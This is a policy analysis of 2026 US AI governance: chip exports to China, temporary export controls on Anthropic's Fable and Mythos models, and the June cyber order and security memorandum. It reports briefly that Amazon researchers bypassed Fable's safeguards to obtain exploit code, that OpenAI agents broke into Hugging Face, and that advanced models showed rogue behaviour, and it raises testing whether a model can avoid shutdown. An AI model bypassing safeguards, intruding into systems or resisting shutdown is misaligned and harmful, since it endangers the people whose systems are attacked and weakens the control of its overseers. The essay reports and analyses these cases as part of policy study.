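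Each approved Chinese company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 H200s (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Running at 40% of their top speed, that many chips would take about a month to do 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the reporting threshold in Biden's order. Many models had passed that threshold by 2025, so one such cluster would not win the race by itself, but several companies could each have one.

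The 25% duty was also a low price for something that might shape the rest of the century. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. The duty on those sales would be about $600 million. The four largest American AI companies planned to spend more than three times that amount on infrastructure every day that year.

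Much of the disagreement depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose a ban would push China into making competitive chips by 2033. If AGI arrives in 2028 and the first country to build it keeps its lead, those chips come too late to matter, and the ban was wise. If AGI arrives in 2045, the ban may have lost American companies a huge market and created a strong competitor 12 years before AGI. Anyone deciding whether to sell the H200 therefore needs at least a rough forecast of when AGI will arrive, but neither Trump nor Lutnick is on record as giving one.

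Critics of the sales don't always base their objections on AGI or when it will arrive, either. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the administration's export policy "incoherent" because officials had loosened controls on China while worrying about competition from Chinese models.

### China holds back

The plan to keep China dependent required China to buy the chips. By January 2026, Sacks himself was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy, according to a Bloomberg headline cited in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

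In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). China let the first limited deliveries through in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. James reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

Kessler, meanwhile, pressed his staff to approve sales licences quickly, sometimes over the objections of other departments, according to a report by The Information cited in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). By November H200s were piling up in Hong Kong because Beijing was holding back approvals.

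This is a problem for Huang's argument. If the Chinese government is determined to have its own chip industry, it can limit imports to protect that industry, and sales of American chips won't keep the country dependent on them. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) say that American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips, as supporters of sales have long warned. But Global Times is a state newspaper, and Beijing has an interest in making controls look futile.

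The delays also made the sales less dangerous than critics feared, because chips sitting in a Hong Kong warehouse can't be used to train models. They did little to weaken the case for seeking market share outside China, since governments in the Gulf or South-East Asia may still end up relying on whichever country sells to them first.

### The rules in late 2026

The United States tightened its policy in November after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead the company.

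Caputo and Curi, who spoke to six high-level sources, report that Trump approved action against suspected diversions in May, in August and again on 5 November. Lutnick and Kessler resisted each time. At the November meeting, Scott Bessent, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer wanted controls, and Elon Musk supported them by phone. Lutnick warned that controls would "start a trade war with China". Trump said, "Let's get it done," but Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back". A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest.

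On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, aimed at a large gap in the chip export controls. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia and certain other countries must now identify who is using their chips, according to the Associated Press story *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026). Exporters also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters have 90 days to get licences for sales already under way, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

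The Commerce Department announced the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Departments don't usually attribute their rules to others, so Commerce may have wanted to distance itself from this one.

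Officials wrote that the restrictions would make it harder for companies from countries of concern to "train advanced SI models". "SI" is Trump's name for AI. If it meant something more advanced, this would be the clearest official statement of the AGI-first view. As it is, the sentence shows that the drafters wanted to limit China's computing power for training, but not what they thought the training would lead to.

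The day after the rule came out, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping H200-class chips to China, but did not say why or for how long. The January licensing policy and the ban on selling China the most advanced chips both seem to remain in force. The H200 can therefore apparently still be exported with a licence, but Nvidia has no plans to do so. The House has passed a bill to extend controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips. Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate on 17 December (EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia's China-Related Chip Risks* (2026)). He had backed out of a hearing planned for 10 December, and the committee's Republican chairman threatened to compel him to appear (ChinaTechNews' *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia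 Chip Exports* (2026)).

### A model too sensitive to export

Lutnick was far less hesitant about restricting an American company. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for cyber defence.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality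 on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick said officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story). A report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards prompted the letter. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

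Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could do everything in the Amazon report. If so, the order did not keep anything in that report out of China's reach. Officials may still have worried about what else a determined attacker could get from Fable.

The order was also legally new, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A Biden rule that Trump's officials had declined to enforce covered a model's weights, the numbers a developer produces by training it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its maker's help. Lutnick instead treated the model itself as controlled technology, and a foreigner's use of it over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions since 2009, his department had told companies that using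 software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his powers.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to.

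Lutnick's controls on Fable only partly fit the AGI-first view. The government appeared to treat the model as too valuable to share, but Lutnick did not say that it was close to AGI, and he lifted the controls once Anthropic had dealt with a particular weakness. He had also restricted ordinary Canadians as strictly as Chinese intelligence officers, whereas someone trying to win a long race to AGI would want to shut China out for years and keep the support of allies.

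The order fits the market-share view even less well, because it showed foreign customers that Washington could cut them off on a Friday evening. Axios reported that within a week Lutnick was at the G7 summit discussing how to expand access to advanced models. The controls look most like an emergency response to a hacking risk. McGuire complained that the administration had first used export controls on AI "to blast an American company" rather than a Chinese one.

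### The argument over Kimi

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, the open model that set off Dean Ball's quarrel with Sacks and Emil Michael. Other officials were more concerned with how Moonshot had built it. Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's technology, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

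Kratsios also said Moonshot had probably used Nvidia chips. The same day, Bessent threatened sanctions and trade restrictions against Chinese companies that carried out "industrial-scale distillation attacks". The Bureau of Industry and Security said it was investigating possible export violations involving Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips.

Kimi exposed a conflict within the market-share view. If a bank in Jakarta runs Kimi on Nvidia chips, America gains a customer for its chips but loses one for its models. Selling chips to Chinese AI companies may keep them dependent on Nvidia, but it also helps them build models that compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. An official who wants America to lead in every layer of the AI stack therefore has to decide which layer matters most.

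Kimi is also a problem for the AGI-first view. If a Chinese company can copy much of an American model's ability by questioning it, then withholding chips is not enough, and the government would also have to control who can use the model. That would have been a stronger argument for Lutnick's June order than the Amazon report, but he lifted the order before K3 came out.

Open models are especially hard to control because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it, and American sanctions have much less force in Jakarta than in the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in August the administration told the leading American developers that it would review their new models, but exempted open models, including Chinese ones. An executive whose company had been briefed on the policy said the exemption made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous.

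Huang disagreed with Bessent and Kratsios about how much to worry. He told Axios that talk of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense" and that policymakers should not act on "science fiction". He also suggested that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage", which is similar to Sacks's complaint about Anthropic. Huang had a commercial interest of his own, because tighter limits on Chinese AI companies would reduce Nvidia's sales.

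### Beliefs about AGI, or other reasons?

Selling China the H200 for a 25% cut is decent evidence that Trump did not hold, or at least did not act on, all three of these beliefs: that AGI was near, that the first country to build it would win for good, and that China needed American chips to get there. A president who believed all three would have been foolish to make the sale. It doesn't show which belief he lacked. He could expect AGI by 2028 and think a chip from 2023 is too old to matter, or he may never have connected AGI with chip sales.

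Lobbying explains much of the administration's chip export policy. Trump reversed the H20 ban after meeting Huang and approved the H200 after months of pressure from him. He later took Huang to China to visit Xi Jinping. Policy tightened within days of Huang's resignation, although the scandal that preceded it was itself a reason to tighten the rules. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* reports that critics are asking whether Lutnick's friendship with Huang weakened his oversight, but this has not been established.

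Relations with Xi better explain the delays of 2026. Trump had approved the H200 after a summit with Xi, and Reuters describes the result as a licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing negotiated. In November Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. He said the United States had "a very good relationship with China right now" and that he could see both sides. But the administration did not always put Xi's goodwill first. It issued its remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi.

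Sacks's market-share argument probably mattered too, because it let officials present sales to a rival as a way of beating it. He believed that AGI was overhyped and had reasons for selling that fitted that belief. The bargaining and the lobbying are enough to explain what Trump and Lutnick did, without assuming that either had a forecast of AGI. Even the officials who wanted tougher controls on 5 November seem to have argued about smuggling and trade. When Lutnick warned of a trade war, they replied that China was already doing to America what he feared. None of the arguments that Caputo and Curi report from that day was about AGI.

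## How security officials responded to dangerous AI capabilities in 2026

Several of the officials who argued over chips in November 2026 had spent the spring arguing over Mythos Preview, an AI model Anthropic announced in April. By 5 June Trump had signed an executive order on the hacking abilities of advanced models and a memorandum on military and intelligence agencies' use of AI. Neither document mentions AGI, and the officials who pressed for action talked mostly about hackers, banks and China.

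### Why Mythos alarmed officials

Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not patched. Mythos could also chain flaws together. For example, one flaw might let an attacker run a program inside a browser, and another might let that program take over the whole computer.

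Speed was the main problem for defenders. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, said in May that patching "at human speed, in weeks to days" would no longer be acceptable (Breaking Defense's *Top Pentagon tech officials optimistic Mythos-style AI tools will improve cyber defense* (2026)). Attackers can study a new patch to work out which flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw in systems that haven't installed the patch. If finding the flaw takes them a month, a hospital that installs the patch within ten days is safe. If AI cuts their work to one day, the same hospital is exposed for nine days.

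Treasury Secretary Bessent was among the first to react. In April he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives to discuss how Mythos might affect their industry, CSIS reports. Vance held his call with technology executives the same month.

Anthropic had limited Mythos to a group of trusted organisations so they could use it to fix their own software. Partly for security reasons, the White House opposed a plan to expand that group from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the government, was using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft products. Other officials were still trying to remove Anthropic's models from federal agencies because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

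OpenAI soon had a similar model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, so restricting only Anthropic would not have contained the danger for long. By early June, Anthropic was giving about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to its model, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

### Bessent, Cairncross and the order Trump pulled

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, began working with the AI companies on an executive order at the end of April. His office's lawyers asked company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the draft bypassed the usual review by other agencies, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico.

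Bessent was worried about risks to critical infrastructure and the financial system, according to unnamed officials cited in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). He and Cairncross disagreed about which of them was responsible for what. By mid-June, Axios reported, Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies believed Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokeswoman said the two were "working closely together".

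Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, sympathised with Bessent's concerns about Mythos and the banks, and helped to reopen communication with Anthropic. Nothing in these accounts suggests that she, Bessent or Cairncross was arguing about when AGI would arrive. If software can break into banks, a Treasury secretary has good reason to act quickly, whatever he expects from AI in the longer term.

In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying whether future models should go through a process "just like an FDA drug". Wiles and David Sacks quickly played this down. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reports that Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

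Sacks said that American laboratories were not "the real issue". He expected Chinese and other models to have advanced hacking abilities "within the next six months or so", and wanted the country to strengthen its computer systems before then. If he was right, reviewing American models could not remove the threat, but it could give defenders time. A bank with early access to a new model, for example, might find and fix the worst flaws in its systems before a hostile group had a model as capable.

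Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May with technology executives present, but he called off the signing a few hours before. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk had all spoken to him since the previous evening. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

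Sacks had reportedly said earlier that week that he would not oppose voluntary testing. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that he later told Trump he feared such testing would become a licensing regime in practice. Someone familiar with the discussions told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted". This person used "doomers" loosely, since the draft was about testing models for their hacking abilities and fixing the flaws they found.

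### The three camps

After the cancelled signing, two unnamed senior White House officials told Politico that there were three main camps in the West Wing. TechCentral.ie summarises them as follows:

- **Sacks** wanted light regulation, to help American companies compete with China.
- **Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael**, at the Pentagon, wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, because they feared that China or other rivals would misuse them.
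- **Wiles and Bessent** wanted companies to let the government see new models first, but voluntarily.

Cairncross was trying to write something that would please the industry and also protect the government.

One official, quoted by Politico and then by The Daily Beast, described Hegseth and Michael as "AI hawks who are afraid of it". The official explained this fear by saying that they thought people could abuse the technology and wanted to keep it out of China's hands. This is a colleague's description, and the two men may have described their own views differently.

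Security officials had another reason to want more control over models like Mythos. It would have given the Pentagon more power over Anthropic, a supplier it distrusted. In February Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and Hegseth had labelled the company a supply chain risk.

Sacks and the people who wanted restrictions both accepted that models would soon be dangerous in hackers' hands. They disagreed about how much the government should impose on American companies in response. None of the three camps' positions depends on a forecast of AGI.

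Officials also fought over who would do the testing. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and the officials closest to industry. In May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, published details of new testing agreements with AI companies. A few days later, according to Axios, its staff were told to take the page down, without an explanation.

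### What the June order requires

Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Most of it is about defending computers. It gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the government's own systems and to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools.

Bessent had the same 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that volunteered. If five companies use AI to look for flaws in the same widely used program, its few maintainers may receive thousands of overlapping reports, some of them wrong. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the searches, check which flaws are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches.

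The section on testing gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following arrangement:

1. Government experts develop a secret benchmark that measures how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, what score makes a model a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
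4. If the model does qualify, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer choose some of those partners together, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Government Executive describes this as a 30-day review before public release, but under the order the 30 days precede the model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before public release. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

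The definition of a covered model depends entirely on hacking ability. It would include a narrow tool that was superb at breaking into computers, and exclude a model that could run most of an AI company's research but was mediocre at hacking. In practice, AI research and hacking both require a great deal of programming skill, so the order would almost certainly cover the first AGI, though the benchmark would measure only its hacking ability.

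The timetable assumes that a developer plans to release the model. For anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, models that a company keeps for its own researchers matter at least as much as released ones. A developer could volunteer such a model for assessment while working on it, but without a planned release there is no date from which to count back 30 days.

CSIS doubts that the order changed much for the companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models for national security risks before release. The order differed from the leaked draft mainly by cutting the maximum period of early access from 90 days to 30.

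The order affected the dispute over responsibilities by putting Bessent in charge of the clearinghouse and requiring him to consult Cairncross, among others. CSIS thought this recognised Bessent's work with the banks, but pointed out that most of the government's cybersecurity expertise was elsewhere.

### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden memorandum on AI in national security. The Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) confirms the date as 5 June, although Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) gives 6 June. That month Trump also signed a memorandum on protecting the computers that handle classified information and support military missions (White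 House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026)).

NSPM-11 is mainly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. It gave agencies 120 days to change how they buy AI, so that they could quickly obtain the most advanced models from several suppliers. Hegseth had 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Other tasks included helping companies protect their models from theft and distillation, and creating a reserve of outside experts whom the government could call on.

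Trump also told agencies to make sure that no company or adversary could disable, degrade or substantially alter an AI system the military relied on without the government's knowledge and approval. In a March interview with Pirate Wires (2026), Michael had described his fear that a supplier would switch off the military's AI. He said that after the American raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic had implied it might withdraw its software if it disliked how the military used it. Anthropic called his account of the exchange false.

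The memorandum uses the phrase "frontier models" without defining it. It uses the broad definition of AI in existing federal law. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives. It requires agencies to prioritize research on both.

That research could be very useful if AGI is near. Steerability is close to what safety researchers call alignment, getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. But an officer whose drone keeps choosing the wrong target needs steerability too. The memorandum defines AI incidents more narrowly, as poor performance and lost or leaked data, including when an adversary causes them. An AI that performed very well while pursuing the wrong goal would not clearly count as an incident.

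| | Executive order, 2 June | Memorandum, 5 June |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Protect computers from hackers who use AI | Get advanced AI to the military and intelligence agencies faster |
| Models covered | Models above a secret threshold of hacking ability | All AI; no definition of "frontier models" |
| Demands on developers | None, since early access is voluntary | Contract terms for companies that supply national security agencies |
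| AGI or superintelligence | No mention | No mention |
| Loss of control | No mention | No mention, but AI must be "steerable, and controllable" |

The memorandum calls AI one of "the most transformative technologies to national security" in American history, but this claim includes no date and is narrower than the claim that AI will transform the whole economy.

Outside experts read the memorandum in opposite ways. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) said it put fast adoption ahead of careful governance, whereas Klare thought both June directives signalled a "more cautious, custodial stance". The memorandum's text partly supports both readings, since Trump wanted agencies to have frontier models "without delay" but also wanted "rigorous" testing.

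Klare cites evidence of rogue behaviour by advanced models as one reason the administration reconsidered its policy. But he quotes no official on the point, and neither directive mentions such behaviour, so his claim is not strong evidence that officials feared losing control of AI. His other explanations, the Mythos announcement and the quarrel with Anthropic, are much easier to connect with what Trump signed.

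### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Federal agencies had by then begun calling all AI "super intelligence", so the name is not a forecast of superintelligence. In *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, Terrill (2026) notes that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

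Clayton's three vice chairs are Michael; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance, Hegseth and Bessent also serve, according to *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026), which describes Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as advisers from outside government. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) counts Sacks as a member. Neither article lists Cairncross or Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI.

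The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report would be due on 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. The report will also cover how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches, and will be followed by recommendations on how agencies could respond better using their existing powers. Fortune reports that Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others.

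Its charter directs members to plan for "SI-enabled threats to our society" while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". "SI-enabled threats" most naturally means threats that people carry out with AI's help, such as cyberattacks, though it could be read generously to include an AI acting against its makers' wishes. Vance made the same complaint about regulatory capture in Paris, and Sacks made it about Anthropic. The instruction is unusual for a group whose first job is to study risks, because it commits members to a view about regulation before they have reported.

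### Security officials in their own words

Hegseth came closest to a forecast in January 2026, three months before the Mythos announcement. At a SpaceX site in Texas, he said that innovation was happening "at a pace we can't even foresee" (Fox Business' *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI*). He also criticised the Pentagon for assuming that technology advances linearly, according to The Washington Times (2026). His remarks could reflect an expectation of rapid takeoff, or just a belief that the Pentagon took too long to buy drones. The plan he was presenting covered drones and space technology as well as AI.

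In the March interview, Michael complained that press reports of his talks with Anthropic dwelt on an "autonomous weapons Skynet scary world", which he considered a red herring. He wanted AI to help shoot down a hypersonic missile when there were only 90 seconds to respond and no time for a person to decide. Anthropic said it objected because its AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, so the two sides were not arguing about whether a superintelligence would rebel.

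In May he talked about Mythos in much the same way as Sacks. He said that software flaws had always existed, but that AI would help defenders find and repair them faster and help attackers exploit them faster. He called Mythos "just slightly ahead" and expected rival companies to produce similar models within about a year, after which their abilities would "mostly" converge. His forecast of a close race fits gradual progress better than one company suddenly leaving the others behind.

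Sutton also predicted that "in six months, there's going to be something that is even better" than Mythos. She and Michael both expected rapid progress in models that find and fix flaws, but neither said in those remarks how capable AI would eventually become.

Michael was still mainly worried about misuse after Trump signed the June order. He called the weaponisation of models concerning and said companies had a responsibility to safeguard them against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). In an October interview with The Information, he threatened AI companies with export controls and other measures if they did not cooperate with the government (*Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*).

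Clayton called AI a national security issue in September and told the *Wall Street Journal* in October that "the risk of not being first is high". He did not say what he wanted America to be first to do, though AGI is the obvious candidate, because being first matters most if there is a finishing line. When the heads of several AI companies proposed a coordinated slowdown, he said he did not think "any American should think that that's a good strategy". This does not show whether he expects AGI soon, since someone could reject a slowdown either because they think AGI is near and China must not get there first, or because they think it is so far away that there is little to slow down for.

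General Joshua Rudd, the director of the NSA, has the most power over which models the June order covers. Under the order, he judges models' hacking ability, which doesn't require forecasting AGI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Trump said he was looking at controls, but Klare's account of the administration's policy two months later quotes no security official describing the break-in.

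### A "doomer moment", or better locks?

Platformer argued in May that the administration was having its own "AI doomer moment". Officials who had mocked safety concerns for a year were now discussing government review of new models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access. Platformer described the mood as something like "a mild panic" and said a growing number of agencies had joined what Sacks once called the doomer industrial complex.

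The reversal is hard to explain unless officials had changed their minds about AI. An official who still thought in April 2026 that AI was just a better web search would not have summoned the heads of the banks. One reason for caution is that the columnist's fiancé worked at Anthropic, as he disclosed, and his argument vindicates the company's warnings. He also wrote before Trump cancelled the first signing of the order and then approved a weaker version. After the order came out, CSIS concluded that Mythos had done "very little to change" the administration's general approach. Platformer correctly predicted a push for tighter controls on chips, but the push didn't come until November.

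Officials had reason to defend computers and patch software whether or not they believed in AGI or expected AI to improve further. Mythos could already find serious flaws, other developers would soon have similar models, and many hospitals and banks were running old software. Those facts are enough to justify nearly everything in the June order.

Sacks had called AGI overhyped, but he wanted stronger defences after Mythos. Michael and Sutton saw an opportunity. Michael hoped that AI would repair old government code and quickly do "what we should have been doing for the last 20 years".

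But Mythos should probably have affected officials' forecasts of AGI as well as their plans for patching. Breaking into a well-defended system requires understanding a large, unfamiliar program, planning many steps and trying something else when a step fails. Those skills are useful for much more than hacking. An official who had not expected AI to have them until 2035 had a reason to expect AGI sooner, and may have done so without telling anybody.

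It would be better evidence of such a change if officials asked companies how much of their AI research their models were doing, or tested whether a model could avoid being shut down. The June order includes neither measure. The memorandum's research on steerability and controllability comes closest, and Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may go further.

The two interpretations conflict less than their labels suggest. A cyberattack that shut down the payments system would be a catastrophe, so officials who began in April to fear one became doomers in a sense. Platformer said they had come to take dangerous models seriously, but it did not say they expected AGI.

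### Congress uses the term

Congress has addressed AGI much more directly. The defence law enacted on 18 December 2025 required Hegseth to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the committee to plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing it, and consider how people could override an AI system.

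An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would go further by having the Pentagon run an "AGI Preparedness Initiative". These texts show that some members of Congress take AGI seriously enough to want a plan for it. They are poor evidence of what Hegseth or Trump thinks, because a president who signs a defence law covering thousands of subjects may not agree with every section.

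The law names the deputy defence secretary as one of the committee's leaders and gives Michael's office a seat. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, the day before the Super Intelligence Force's, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The Pentagon's committee has to report on the path to AGI, while Clayton's group can discuss hacking and biological weapons without using the term.
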